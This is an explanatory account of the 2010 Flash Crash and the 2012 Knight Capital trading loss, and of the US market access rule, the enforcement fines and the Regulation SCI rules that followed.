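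They also worried that exchanges would cancel trades afterwards. Suppose a firm buys 1,000 shares at $14 in the middle of the crash and sells them at $38 a minute later, as the price recovers towards $40. It seems to have made $24,000. If the exchange then cancels the purchase as an obvious error but lets the sale stand, the firm owes 1,000 shares it doesn't have. It must buy them at $40, so it loses $2,000. Exchanges did cancel more than 20,000 trades that day, in over 300 securities, at prices 60% or more away from those of 2:40 pm. Until they announced that threshold, nobody could know which trades would stand.

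Pausing was therefore a sensible way for each firm to avoid a possible loss, but it left fewer buyers for everyone else. If ten market makers each offer to buy 1,000 shares at close to the current price, an investor can sell 5,000 shares at about that price. But if seven of them have paused, the investor's order sells only 3,000 shares there and the other 2,000 at much lower prices. That further drop may set off the safeguards of the last three firms.

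Some firms kept trading but widened their spreads, offered fewer shares, or went back to trading by hand, which limited them to a few shares at a time. Several other firms that normally fill small investors' orders themselves began sending the sell orders to the exchanges, which added to the selling pressure when few buyers were left there.

### What the trading records show about the fast firms

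High-frequency firms attracted much of the blame. The most detailed evidence about them comes from *The Flash Crash*, a 2017 paper by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in the *Journal of Finance*. It uses data on every regular E-mini trade during the day sessions of 3 to 6 May, with codes identifying the accounts on both sides, more than 15,000 in all.

The researchers looked for accounts that bought and sold throughout the day without building up a large position. They labelled the 16 most active accounts High Frequency Traders and the others, nearly 200 on an average day, Market Makers. They based these labels only on the three days before the crash, so an account that behaved strangely on 6 May stayed in its group.

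The 16 accounts made up 34% of trading volume before the crash and 29% on the day. Since total volume more than doubled, they must have traded at least 65% more contracts than usual. As a group, they did not abandon the futures market the way many market makers abandoned individual shares.

But they were not willing to hold much. Their combined position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the Market Makers' never exceeded 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, investors reducing their holdings sold about 30,000 more contracts than investors buying to keep bought. Other traders bought most of the difference, and many were probably arbitrageurs who sold shares at the same time.

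Kirilenko and colleagues also compared changes in traders' positions with changes in price, second by second. The Market Makers tended to buy while the price was falling and sell while it was rising, as expected of firms that wait for others to trade with them. The High Frequency Traders tended to do the opposite. In the three days before the crash, the price rose in the second after they bought and stayed higher for the next 20 seconds, which fits the sniping of stale quotes. When prices fell on 6 May, the Market Makers' trading pattern changed but the High Frequency Traders' did not.

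The fastest traders seem to have behaved during the crash as they did on any other day, but they could still have done harm. Selling a few hundred contracts into a small dip makes little difference when thousands of buy orders are waiting, but it can push the price down a long way when there are almost none. In a draft of the same paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In 2014 Kirilenko and colleagues still wrote that these traders had contributed to it by demanding to trade at once, ahead of others. The published version is more careful and makes no causal claim from the second-by-second comparison, because prices and traders' positions affect each other.

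The records also contain only completed trades, so they can help show who sold but not which firms cancelled their buy orders or when.

### The dispute over causes

The day after the regulators published their report, CME Group objected to its emphasis on the selling program. CME argued that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and that the program accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes when the price fell fastest. More than half of the program's selling took place while the price was rising. CME added that the orders were small, legitimate and adapted to the market, and that traders were pessimistic well before the program started.

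CME had a reputation to defend, because the regulators traced the trigger to the exchange it ran. But its figures are compatible with the regulators'. Every trade adds to total volume, even when one fast firm resells a contract to another and neither wants to keep it. By the time of the pause, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, while the 16 fastest accounts and the Market Makers together never held more than 6,000. The program's rule of selling 9% of the previous minute's volume may partly explain its low share of sales. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the earlier minute's volume is only 4.5% of the later minute's.

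Another disagreement concerns how the program sold. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program only placed orders that waited for buyers, which would make it harder to blame for pushing the price down. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that about half of the program's sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen also suggest that the link between the E-mini and the fund that tracks the index may have broken down during the crash, which would have cut the futures market off from buyers elsewhere.

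In April 2015 British police arrested a new suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. American prosecutors had requested the arrest and accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade. According to the American authorities, his program kept large sell orders a little above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved. This made it look as if there were many sellers, so other traders, and programs that read the order book, would lower their own prices, and he could then buy cheaply. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016. In 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

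His plea established that he had broken the law, but not that he had caused the crash. He had used similar methods on many other days without a crash, and according to the authorities he switched off the program at about 2:40 pm, before the steepest part of the fall. His orders may still have discouraged buyers earlier in the afternoon. CME's staff had reviewed the most active traders in the hour around the crash, a period with more than 3 million messages, and found no anomalies. After the arrest, CME Group (2015) repeated that the futures market had not caused the crash and claimed that regulators had agreed. That claim is hard to reconcile with the regulators' 2010 report, which starts its account of the crash with a sale of futures.

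Bart Chilton, one of the CFTC's commissioners, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", and this still seems the most reasonable view. Nervous investors, a huge sale without a price limit, fast firms that would not hold what they bought and market makers that paused all plausibly contributed. How much each mattered is unsettled, because nobody can rerun the afternoon without the selling program, or with the program but without Sarao. There is strong evidence that the program mattered, but much weaker evidence that it would have caused a crash on a calmer day. The company's earlier sale, which took more than five hours, suggests that the speed of selling mattered as much as the amount.

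### Trading pauses and price bands

American stock exchanges already had circuit breakers, which stop all trading after a large fall in the market. They did not trigger on 6 May because the Dow Jones index fell just over 9% and the lowest threshold was 10%. In June 2010 the SEC (2010) approved a five-minute pause in trading, on every venue, for any covered share whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. That November it approved a ban on stub quotes and adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers to have pre-trade controls.

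Price bands began to replace the individual pauses in 2013. For most of the day, shares in most large companies could trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. If the market in a share stayed at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share paused for five minutes. Under this system, Accenture's shares could not have dropped from about $40 to one cent in a few seconds.

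New market-wide circuit breakers took effect the same year. They stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, and they close the market for the day at 20%. The 8.6% fall on 6 May 2010 would have triggered the first halt. The new breakers halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

A pause gives people time to check their data and restart their systems, but they may also decide to stay away. The regulators' advisory committee thought CME's five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after important news, as FOW reported in *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Hautsch and Horvath (2015), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, used order book data from NASDAQ, a large American exchange, to study the pauses introduced after the crash. They found that pauses tended to interrupt runs of price moves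 in one direction and help the market find a more accurate price, but did not calm markets once trading resumed. The possibility of a pause also changed how traders behaved beforehand.

All these measures respond to prices, so they may not stop a faulty program that loses money without moving the price.

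## Knight Capital on 1 August 2012, from a missed server to a $460 million loss

Knight Capital, a broker-dealer and market maker in Jersey City, lost about $460 million in 2012 because its order router kept trading for customers whose orders it had already filled. The fullest account of the failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which settled the agency's case against the firm. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. In its own filings, Knight also said the trouble began when it installed trading software.

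Knight's trading, for itself and its customers, made up about 10% of all trading in American listed shares in 2011 and 2012. Its router, SMARS, accounted for 1% or more of all trading in those shares. SMARS received parent orders from other parts of Knight's platform and split them into child orders. It followed fixed rules, and the fault was in code that was years old.

### The code that Knight left in place

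The New York Stock Exchange planned to open its Retail Liquidity Program, a new system for executing individual investors' orders, on 1 August 2012. *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) notes that the program had received approval only a month before. Knight had good reason to be ready on the first day because it handled 29% of the average monthly volume of share trading by individuals in early 2012, according to Financial Planning's *Knight's Shining Armor*. The short deadline may have put its programmers under pressure, but the SEC does not blame the deadline for their mistakes.

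To take part, Knight's programmers wrote new code for SMARS to replace the code for Power Peg, an old function that the firm had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order that had once switched on Power Peg. A "yes" would send the order to the new retail program if the server had the new code, but would start Power Peg if it still had the old code.

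By then Power Peg no longer worked properly. It had originally used a counter of the shares already traded for a parent order to determine when to stop. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code to use it in another application. Nobody retested Power Peg afterwards. The defect did no harm for seven years, because no order called Power Peg.

These decisions were dangerous in combination, because a broken function was still on the servers and a new type of order could now start it. None of them looked dangerous at the time. Leaving old code alone takes less work than removing it, and reusing a flag presumably meant fewer changes to the systems that passed orders to SMARS.

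### Seven servers out of eight

SMARS ran on eight servers. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time over successive days. This resembles the phased releases that the FCA later found at other trading firms, and it can reveal a problem before the new code is running everywhere. But the retail program had not opened yet, so presumably no live orders for it could expose a mistake. Phased installation also requires someone to confirm at the end that every server has the new version.

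A technician failed to copy the code to the eighth server. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

Signs of the mistake appeared before the market opened on the morning of the launch. Some customers had sent pre-market orders for the new program, and SMARS began processing them. From about 8:01 am, an internal system at Knight sent automatic e-mails that named SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight's staff had received 97 of these messages by the opening at 9:30.

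Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Anyone who opened one would also have needed to know what Power Peg was, nine years after the firm had stopped using it. Still, the SEC considers the e-mails an opportunity to fix the fault before trading began. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the market opened either.

### Why a filled order kept trading

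Knight's code is not public, but a short loop reproduces the fault as the SEC describes it. The first version below has the counter in its original place, and the second shows the loop after Knight moved the counter in 2005.

```
Power Peg with its counter

    filled = 0
    while filled < parent_quantity:
        send a child order
        filled = filled + shares traded

Power Peg after Knight moved the counter

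    filled = 0
    while filled < parent_quantity:
        send a child order
        (no line here adds to "filled")
```

Suppose a customer wants to buy 300 shares, and each child order buys 100.

| Child order | Shares bought so far | Count with the counter | Next step | Count without it | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | Send another | 0 | Send another |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | Send another | 0 | Send another |
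| 3 | 300 | 300 | Stop | 0 | Send another |
| 4 | 400 | – | – | 0 | Send another |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | – | – | 0 | Send another |

Without the counter, the program compares zero with 300 every time, so it keeps sending orders. The customer gets the 300 shares, and Knight is left with the rest.

Another part of Knight's order system recorded that the parent orders were filled, but it did not pass this information to SMARS. The exchanges could not easily spot the problem either, because each child order looked like any other small order.

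### The repair that spread the fault

When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled orders for the retail program correctly, while the eighth started Power Peg. Senior staff soon saw large positions building up in Knight's 33 Account, which temporarily held several kinds of positions, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any parent order. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

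Knight's technology team looked for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, the team uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working.

Going back to the previous version was understandable, because it often helps when a system fails on the day of a software change. But it is safe only if the old software can handle the incoming orders. Here the previous version contained Power Peg, the source of the problem, and customers' orders for the retail program still arrived with the flag set to "yes", so more parent orders now started Power Peg on the seven servers too.

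The team could have stopped the losses by disconnecting SMARS, even without knowing the cause. But that would have left some customers' orders unfilled, and someone with enough authority would have had to make the decision. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff lacked the clear guidance they needed on when to disconnect a faulty system.

### What 212 orders became

In about 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 parent orders into 4 million executions (individual trades) in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. On average, each parent order led to about 18,900 executions of about 100 shares each. In its press release, the SEC (2013) refers to 4 million orders, but in its full order on the case it counts 4 million executions and gives the number of child orders only as "millions".

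By the time Knight stopped the router, it had a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 of the stocks, meaning it had bought far more than it had sold. In the other 74, it had a net short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it would have to buy back. Together these positions came to $6.65 billion, more than four times the $1.5 billion of equity (assets minus debts) that Knight had reported at the end of June.

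Knight's long and short positions nearly offset each other. If all the prices had fallen by 1%, Knight would have lost about $35 million on the shares it held and gained about $31.5 million on those it had sold short. A manager who looked only at the difference between the two positions would have seen exposure of $350 million, about a twentieth of their combined size.

Most of the danger therefore came from the prices of individual stocks, which Knight's own trading had moved. In 75 stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20% of trading volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, it accounted for more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

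If a faulty program buys steadily and pushes a share from $10 to $11, it pays about $10.50 on average. The price may drift back to $10 once the buying stops, and the firm then sells at a loss of nearly 5%. The firm loses money on short positions by selling as prices fall and buying back after they recover. Knight lost about $460 million, roughly 7% of its combined position, which fits price moves of this kind.

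If the trades had been spread evenly over the 45 minutes, Knight would have made about 1,500 trades a second and added about $2.5 million a second to its combined position. The following table assumes that even rate and a loss of 7% of the position, whatever its size.

| Time until someone stops the router | Combined position | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $170,000 |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
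| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The table assumes that the position grew evenly, which it did not. It probably grew more slowly at first, when only one server was faulty, and smaller positions would have moved prices less. Even so, a decision within five minutes to disconnect the router might have saved Knight about $400 million.

### The safeguards that were missing

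Knight's other safeguards included checks for erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that filled customers' orders internally. All of them came before SMARS. The 212 parent orders were genuine, so those checks had no errors to catch. The error arose in SMARS itself, the last software that orders passed through before reaching the market, where Knight had few controls.

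The main gaps, according to the SEC, were these:

| Stage | What Knight lacked | What it had |
|---|---|---|
| Installing code | A second check and a written procedure for SMARS | Written procedures in other groups |
| Sending orders | A comparison of orders leaving SMARS with those entering it | Checks at earlier stages and a cap on prices |
| Limiting positions | An automatic stop when the firm exceeded its limits | A $2 million limit on the 33 Account that no software enforced |
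| Noticing a problem | Automatic alerts about the firm's exposure | A monitoring tool that people had to watch |
| Responding | A procedure for disconnecting a faulty system | A technology team working on the live system |

Comparing the orders coming in with those going out would have caught this fault almost immediately. In the earlier example, a separate check would have recorded that the customer wanted 300 shares and blocked the fourth child order. The check would have had to keep its own count, because Power Peg's count stayed at zero.

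SMARS had a price cap that stopped child orders from trading at prices more than 9.5% worse than the best price available when the parent order arrived. But the cap did not cover orders that Knight received before the opening and intended for the opening auction, which included the 212 parent orders. Even where it applied, the cap did not limit how many duplicate orders the router could send at acceptable prices.

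The $2 million limit on the 33 Account applied to the gross position, so long and short positions could not cancel out. A hard stop at that limit would have acted in about eight-tenths of a second if the position grew evenly, or in about eight seconds if it grew at only a tenth of the average rate at first. Some orders already on their way to exchanges would still have traded, but the loss would have been tiny compared with the actual one.

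Instead, Knight relied on a tool called PMON, which showed positions after the trades had happened. PMON did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate.

Knight had the technical ability to build automatic stops, since one of its trading groups already used them to shut down certain strategies when their results passed a set limit. The firm had not built the same protection for SMARS, its order router, perhaps because people thought of the router as a way to deliver trades and not as something that could take a position of its own.

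Some of the SEC's suggestions benefit from hindsight. Nobody in 2005 could have known that a new retail program would one day reuse the Power Peg flag. But a limit on the firm's total position doesn't require such foresight, because it works the same way whether the cause is old code, bad data or a typing error.

### The $7.5 million warning

Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million through a related weakness in October 2011. It used test data one weekend to practise recovering from a disaster, and on Monday morning one of its market-making desks was still using that data by mistake to quote prices automatically.

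Knight responded by limiting the system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to its disaster recovery checklist. These repairs were sensible but covered only one system. Knight did not consider more broadly whether any of its systems could send erroneous orders, and it still had no way to test whether they were using outdated data.

The two failures had different technical causes, so fixing the first could not have prevented the second. In both cases, software sent unwanted orders and no general control blocked them. A firm-wide stop installed after the first loss would probably have contained the August loss, which was about 60 times as large.

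Knight had also reviewed its controls before and after the market access rule took effect in July 2011. Its compliance department led the first review, which mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. This method can find broken controls but is bad at finding missing ones. The reviewers did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

Later reviews had the same gap, and staff disagreed about whether some of the procedures required them to judge if a control was good enough or only to confirm that it existed. The procedure for judging the controls did not cover firm-wide limits or checks for duplicate orders, the two kinds of control that Knight needed most on 1 August.

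The reviewers also worked from an incomplete written description of Knight's systems. Knight did not add its Lead Market Making desk, which had used the test data, until July 2012. The desk had experienced other erroneous trades in the months before.

Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC's market abuse unit, told firms to ask "what would happen if the component malfunctions" about each part of each system, according to the SEC. In its reviews, Knight checked whether good orders could pass safely through SMARS but never considered that SMARS itself might create bad ones.

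### Why most of the trades stood

Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange* reports that Knight asked its market-making customers that morning to send orders for listed shares elsewhere while the fault was still affecting its business. The unwanted positions still belonged to Knight unless the exchanges cancelled the trades.

Knight wanted many of the trades cancelled, but the SEC refused to depart from its rules, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial* (2012). The rules dated from the months after the May 2010 crash, during which uncertainty over cancelled trades had discouraged firms from buying. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010) set fixed thresholds. In an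 event involving 20 or more securities outside the individual trading pauses, exchanges would cancel only trades at prices at least 30% away from a reference price.

The same order limited the special treatment of technical malfunctions to those in an exchange's own systems, which excluded faults at trading firms. Knight had commented on the proposal in July 2010, favoring principles over numerical thresholds, especially for shares that rarely trade. That approach might have given exchanges more room to help Knight in 2012, but other firms would then have been less sure that their trades would stand.

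City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reports that the exchange examined irregular trading in 140 shares but cancelled trades in only six. One of the six was Wizzard Software, a small company whose shares rose from the previous day's close of $3.50 to as high as $14.76. The exchange cancelled Wizzard trades at $4.68 and above, a threshold 30% higher than $3.60. A purchase at $4.60 therefore stood, although the price was almost a third above the previous day's close.

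Most of Knight's trades were probably much closer to normal prices. For a share that started at $10, Knight could have bought at $12.90 without crossing a 30% threshold. SEC chair Mary Schapiro credited the new trading pauses with halting some of the affected shares, in a statement reported in CMS's *SEC* (2012). But only a large price move within five minutes triggered a pause, so the pauses could not end a fault spread over 154 shares.

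Schapiro defended the decision to let the trades stand, saying in Financial Planning's *Schapiro* that there was no good reason to "socialize the losses from their technology mistakes broadly through the markets". Cancelling the trades would have shifted some of the cost to people who had traded with Knight in good faith. Some of them had probably already used the money or shares in other trades.

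On the day of the failure, the SEC published a plan by NASDAQ to compensate firms for problems during Facebook's first share sale that spring. Knight had lost $35.4 million in that episode and hoped to recover part of it. Those problems had arisen at the exchange, whereas the fault in August was Knight's own.

### Selling the positions

After the router stopped, Knight still had to sell the shares it had bought and buy back those it had sold short, so its loss was not yet final. The next day, the firm announced that it had sold the unwanted shares and lost $440 million. Popper (2012), in the New York Times, calculated this as about $10 million for each minute of the fault.

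CNBC reported that Goldman Sachs had helped Knight dispose of the positions, according to The Markets Are Open's *All Eyes On Knight Capital Group Inc. (NYSE:KCG) Now After Recent Turmoil* (2012). The report relied on unnamed sources and described the $440 million as the bank's charge for the transaction. This is probably misleading, because Knight estimated its entire loss at the same figure. If Goldman did take the positions, it would have wanted a discount for the risk of reselling them, and that discount would have been only part of the $440 million.

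Published figures for the loss differ mainly because some include related costs. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2012, puts the trading loss at $457.6 million, or $468.1 million with related legal and professional costs. The SEC rounds the trading loss to $460 million in one passage and gives it as more than $460 million in others. The trading loss was nearly two and a half times Knight's pre-tax profit for 2011.

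All of it was a malfunction loss, including whatever part came from price changes while Knight was selling.

### A rescue in five days

The loss was a little less than a third of Knight's equity, so on paper the firm could have absorbed it. But a trading firm depends on other firms to send it orders and to trust that it will pay for trades that settle a few days later. In its second-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2012), Knight Capital Group reported reduced orders, pressure on its available cash and damage to the confidence of customers and trading partners. It also said there had been substantial doubt about its ability to stay in business.

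Knight also claimed in that report that its broker-dealers had met their capital requirements at all times. This is hard to reconcile with the SEC's finding of "significant net capital problems" (net capital is the cushion of liquid assets that a broker-dealer must hold). Knight made the claim only days after the failure, when it badly needed to reassure customers.

On Monday 6 August, five days after the fault, six investors put $400 million into the company. Jefferies designed the deal and invested alongside Blackstone, Getco, Stephens, Stifel and TD Ameritrade. Knight Capital Group (2012) said in a notice that without immediate action, the loss of confidence would have threatened its ability to operate.

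Some of the rescuers had a commercial interest in Knight's survival. Financial Planning reports that in the previous quarter, Stifel had sent Knight 38% of its customers' market orders in shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange, and TD Ameritrade had sent it 9%. Both could have used other firms, but replacing Knight at short notice would have been inconvenient. Getco, another rescuer, was a high-frequency trading firm that competed with Knight.

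The investors received preferred shares, which paid a dividend of 2% a year and could be exchanged for ordinary shares at $1.50 each. They would also get three seats on the board, according to Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue*. Their $400 million could be converted into about 267 million new ordinary shares. Knight had about 98 million before, so full conversion would give the investors about 73% of the company.

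Knight didn't even receive the full $400 million. Fees and other costs of the deal took $40.5 million, or about a tenth.

The rescue money restored confidence quickly, and Knight Capital Group reported that trading volumes in its electronic execution business were substantially back to their earlier level by the end of September. A JP Morgan analyst had predicted that the rescue would lead to a breakup. Instead, Knight lost its independence through a merger with Getco, agreed on 19 December. FX Markets' *Knight Capital and Getco merger to close in Q2* valued the deal at roughly $1.4 billion and reported that Getco's chief executive, Daniel Coleman, would run the combined company.

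Getco had beaten a rival bid from Virtu, according to WatersTechnology's *Knight Capital and Getco Complete Transformation to KCG*. The merger took effect on 1 July 2013, when both firms became subsidiaries of a new company called KCG.

### Who bore the loss

Knight's existing shareholders bore most of the cost. Their company lost $457.6 million, and they then had to give up most of their ownership on poor terms. Financial Planning reports that they lost 70% of their equity in the firm.

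The annual report gives a rough idea of what the rescue cost. The investors could convert their preferred shares at less than the market price, so Knight had to record the value of that discount, $373.4 million, as if it had paid them a dividend. By this accounting measure, the rescue cost the old shareholders more than the trading loss, which was about $300 million after tax at the company's overall rate for the year.

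The investors who rescued Knight did well. If all the remaining preferred shares had been converted in February 2013, Knight would have had about 375 million ordinary shares. At a price of $1.4 billion for the company, each share would have been worth about $3.70, roughly two and a half times what the investors had paid. They had taken a risk, because nobody could be sure in August 2012 that customers would return.

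Taxpayers probably covered part of the loss too. Knight recorded a tax benefit of $189.6 million for 2012, about 35% of its total pre-tax loss that year. The saving depended on Knight being able to offset the loss against profits from other years. The government later collected a $12 million penalty from Knight, less than 3% of the trading loss.

Knight said the erroneous orders had not harmed its clients. The orders did distort prices for other investors, and the SEC notes that some got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones. Much of the $457.6 million became profit for those who sold to Knight at inflated prices or bought from it at depressed ones. Investors who bought the same shares as Knight that morning may have lost money.

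## The rules before and after Knight, and how they are enforced

The main American rule against failures like Knight's was already in force when Knight failed. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, in November 2010. Brokers had to comply with most of it from 14 July 2011, more than a year before Power Peg began to trade, and with the rest from 30 November 2011. The rule covers every broker-dealer that can send orders directly to an exchange or alternative trading system, whether it trades for customers or for itself.

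### What the market access rule demands

The SEC was especially worried about a different danger, naked access, in which some brokers let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without any of the broker's checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which sets out the final rule and the reasons for it, gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Knight's router traded at less than half that rate, but did so for 45 minutes.

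The rule requires a broker to set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading, and the broker's systems must automatically reject any order that would exceed them. Orders the broker has already sent count toward the limits, even if they haven't traded yet. Suppose a firm has a limit of $10 million, holds shares worth $7 million and has buy orders worth $2 million waiting in the book. If it tries to send another buy order for $2 million, the system must block it because the total would be $11 million. If the system left out the waiting orders, it would calculate a total of $9 million and let the new order through.

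Firms that cancel most of their orders complained that this would overstate their risk and force them to offer fewer shares. In response, the SEC allowed a broker to discount its waiting orders if a reasonable model shows that few of them will trade, but the broker must keep checking that the model is accurate. In the example, a firm that could show only half of its orders trade might count the two orders as $2 million instead of $4 million, and the new order would pass.

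A broker's systems must also reject orders whose price or size looks like a mistake, or that seem to duplicate earlier orders. In the SEC's example of a typing error, someone enters an order for 2,000 shares at $2 as 2 shares at $2,000. Duplicates are harder to catch, because a router that splits a large parent order into child orders may legitimately send dozens of identical ones. Some firms asked the SEC to drop or relax this requirement. The SEC kept it, but said brokers could consider each customer's usual trading when deciding which orders are suspicious.

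Brokers must also keep a written description of their controls and review at least once a year whether they work. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

Nearly all of the 47 comment letters the SEC received supported the rule's aim. Some firms argued that it should cover only naked access, and one warned of costly and duplicative regulation. The SEC replied that a faulty order is a risk no matter whose money is being traded. It added that traditional brokers and firms trading their own money often had most of the necessary controls already, so the rule should have "a minimal impact" on prudent firms. Knight both acted as a broker and traded its own money, and in 2011 it assessed its controls and concluded that they complied.

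Others wanted exchanges to check the orders, since an exchange could apply the same test to everyone. The SEC welcomed such checks as an addition but left the main responsibility with brokers. It made an exception for brokers that forward orders from one exchange to another to get a better price, as the law requires, because those orders have just passed another broker's checks. Even these brokers must block erroneous and duplicate orders, so the SEC had already allowed for a router introducing errors after the earlier checks. Knight's router, which the exception did not cover, later introduced errors in this way.

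### How Knight broke the rule

In its 2013 order, the SEC found that Knight had violated every main part of the rule:

| What the rule demands | What the SEC found at Knight |
|---|---|
| Automatic capital limits for the whole firm | No firm-wide limit could block orders, and the limits for some trading groups ignored orders that had not yet traded |
| Blocks on erroneous and duplicate orders | No adequate check on orders as they left SMARS |
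| A system of controls for the risks of market access | No adequate procedures for installing code, handling unused code or responding to a fault |
| A written description of the controls | A description that was still incomplete, and partly inaccurate, in the summer of 2012 |
| A review at least once a year | Reviews that did not adequately consider a malfunction in SMARS |
| Certification by the chief executive | A certificate that did not state that the controls complied |

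The defective certificate resulted from a drafting error. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, which is weaker than saying it complied. He did not notice the difference and believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed statements for him with a similar error, and they too believed that Knight complied. He also knew that staff were still adding important systems to the written description of the controls.

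Better wording in the certificate would not have prevented the failure. The chief executive relied on reviews that had missed the problem, so even a correctly worded certificate would have been false. The certificate is meant to give senior managers a personal reason to find out whether the controls work, but that helps only if someone tells them about problems.

Knight also broke two rules on short selling. The router sold shares that Knight did not own, but the firm had not arranged to borrow them and marked the orders as ordinary sales. The SEC called the violations willful. In American securities law, a violation is willful if the firm knew what it was doing, even if it did not know it was breaking a rule.

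The case against Knight was the SEC's first enforcement case under the market access rule. The SEC imposed a $12 million penalty, censured the firm (a formal reprimand), and ordered it not to violate the same rules again. The case named only the firm, not any of its managers. By then Knight belonged to KCG, so investors who had not owned Knight when it failed bore some of the penalty.

Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed, tested and installed software for all its critical systems, along with its order routers, firm-wide limits and plans for responding to a fault. Knight could propose alternatives to recommendations it found too burdensome, but the consultant had the final word. After certifying that Knight had made the changes, the consultant had 180 days to complete a further review of how they were working.

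To protect the consultant's independence, the terms barred Knight from dismissing the consultant without the SEC's approval or offering them other work until two years after the job ended. They probably did more than the fine to reduce the risk of another failure, because they covered the whole firm, unlike Knight's repairs after the test-data loss of 2011.

### Fines compared with losses and revenues

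The SEC later brought a case over a router failure at Goldman Sachs that closely resembled Knight's. In August 2013, about a year after Knight's failure, Goldman's router sent roughly 16,000 mispriced options orders to exchanges in less than an hour. (An option is the right to buy or sell something at a set price.) A configuration error had turned conditional orders into live ones and given them all a price of $1. As at Knight, a price check did not cover orders sent before the market opened. Automatic blocks stopped some of the orders, but an employee lifted several of the blocks, against the firm's written policy.

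The exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades, which reduced Goldman's loss to about $38 million. The SEC fined Goldman $7 million in 2015.

The rule also holds brokers responsible for what their customers do. In October 2012 a trader at Rochdale Securities, a small broker that reached the market through Morgan Stanley, bought a huge quantity of Apple shares without authorisation. Rochdale lost about $5 million and went out of business. The SEC fined Morgan Stanley $4 million in 2014 because it had raised Rochdale's trading limit from $200 million to as much as $750 million without properly checking that this was safe. Order limits are supposed to work whatever the cause, including fraud by a person, as in this case.

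| Firm fined | Trading loss | Fine | Fine as a share of the loss | Fine as a share of the firm's annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2013 | $460 million | $12 million | 3% | 0.9% |
| Morgan Stanley, 2014 | $5 million (Rochdale's) | $4 million | About 75% | 0.01% |
| Goldman Sachs, 2015 | $38 million | $7 million | 18% | 0.02% |

The last column is based on revenue of about $1.4 billion for Knight in 2011 and $34 billion for each of the two banks in 2014. Goldman's fine equaled about two hours of revenue, averaged over every hour of the year.

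Fines did not rise in proportion to losses. That may not matter much when the firm bears the loss, as Knight did, because the loss punishes it far more than any of these fines. It matters more when other people bear the losses. In 2016 the SEC fined Merrill Lynch $12.5 million, slightly more than it fined Knight, over faulty controls that had contributed to at least 15 brief crashes in individual stocks. For one stock that traded only about 79,000 shares a day, Merrill had set its limit at 5 million shares per order, which was so high that it could hardly ever block anything.

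Three or four cases cannot show how well the rule works. Nobody publishes a list of the faulty orders that pre-trade controls have blocked, and firms have little reason to announce them.

### Regulation SCI and the brokers it leaves out

The SEC's main new technology rule after Knight's failure was Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), adopted in November 2014. It covers stock exchanges, clearing agencies, the larger alternative trading systems and the companies that combine market data from different exchanges, but not firms like Knight. The organizations it covers must test their systems, plan for breakdowns, review their technology every year and promptly report serious problems to the SEC.

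The SEC had good reason to regulate exchanges' systems, because NASDAQ's had broken down during Facebook's IPO in 2012 and everyone who trades a share depends on the exchange that lists it. But Regulation SCI covers broker-dealers only if they run a large enough alternative trading system, so it did not apply to an order router like SMARS.

In March 2023 the SEC proposed adding the largest broker-dealers, including those that handled at least 10% of trading in listed shares. Knight handled about that share before its failure. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, according to Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals*. All but one of the 14 withdrawn proposals were made under the previous chair, Gary Gensler, and the agency did not explain the withdrawals, according to *SEC Withdraws 14 Proposed Rules* (Tang and Schmieder, 2025).

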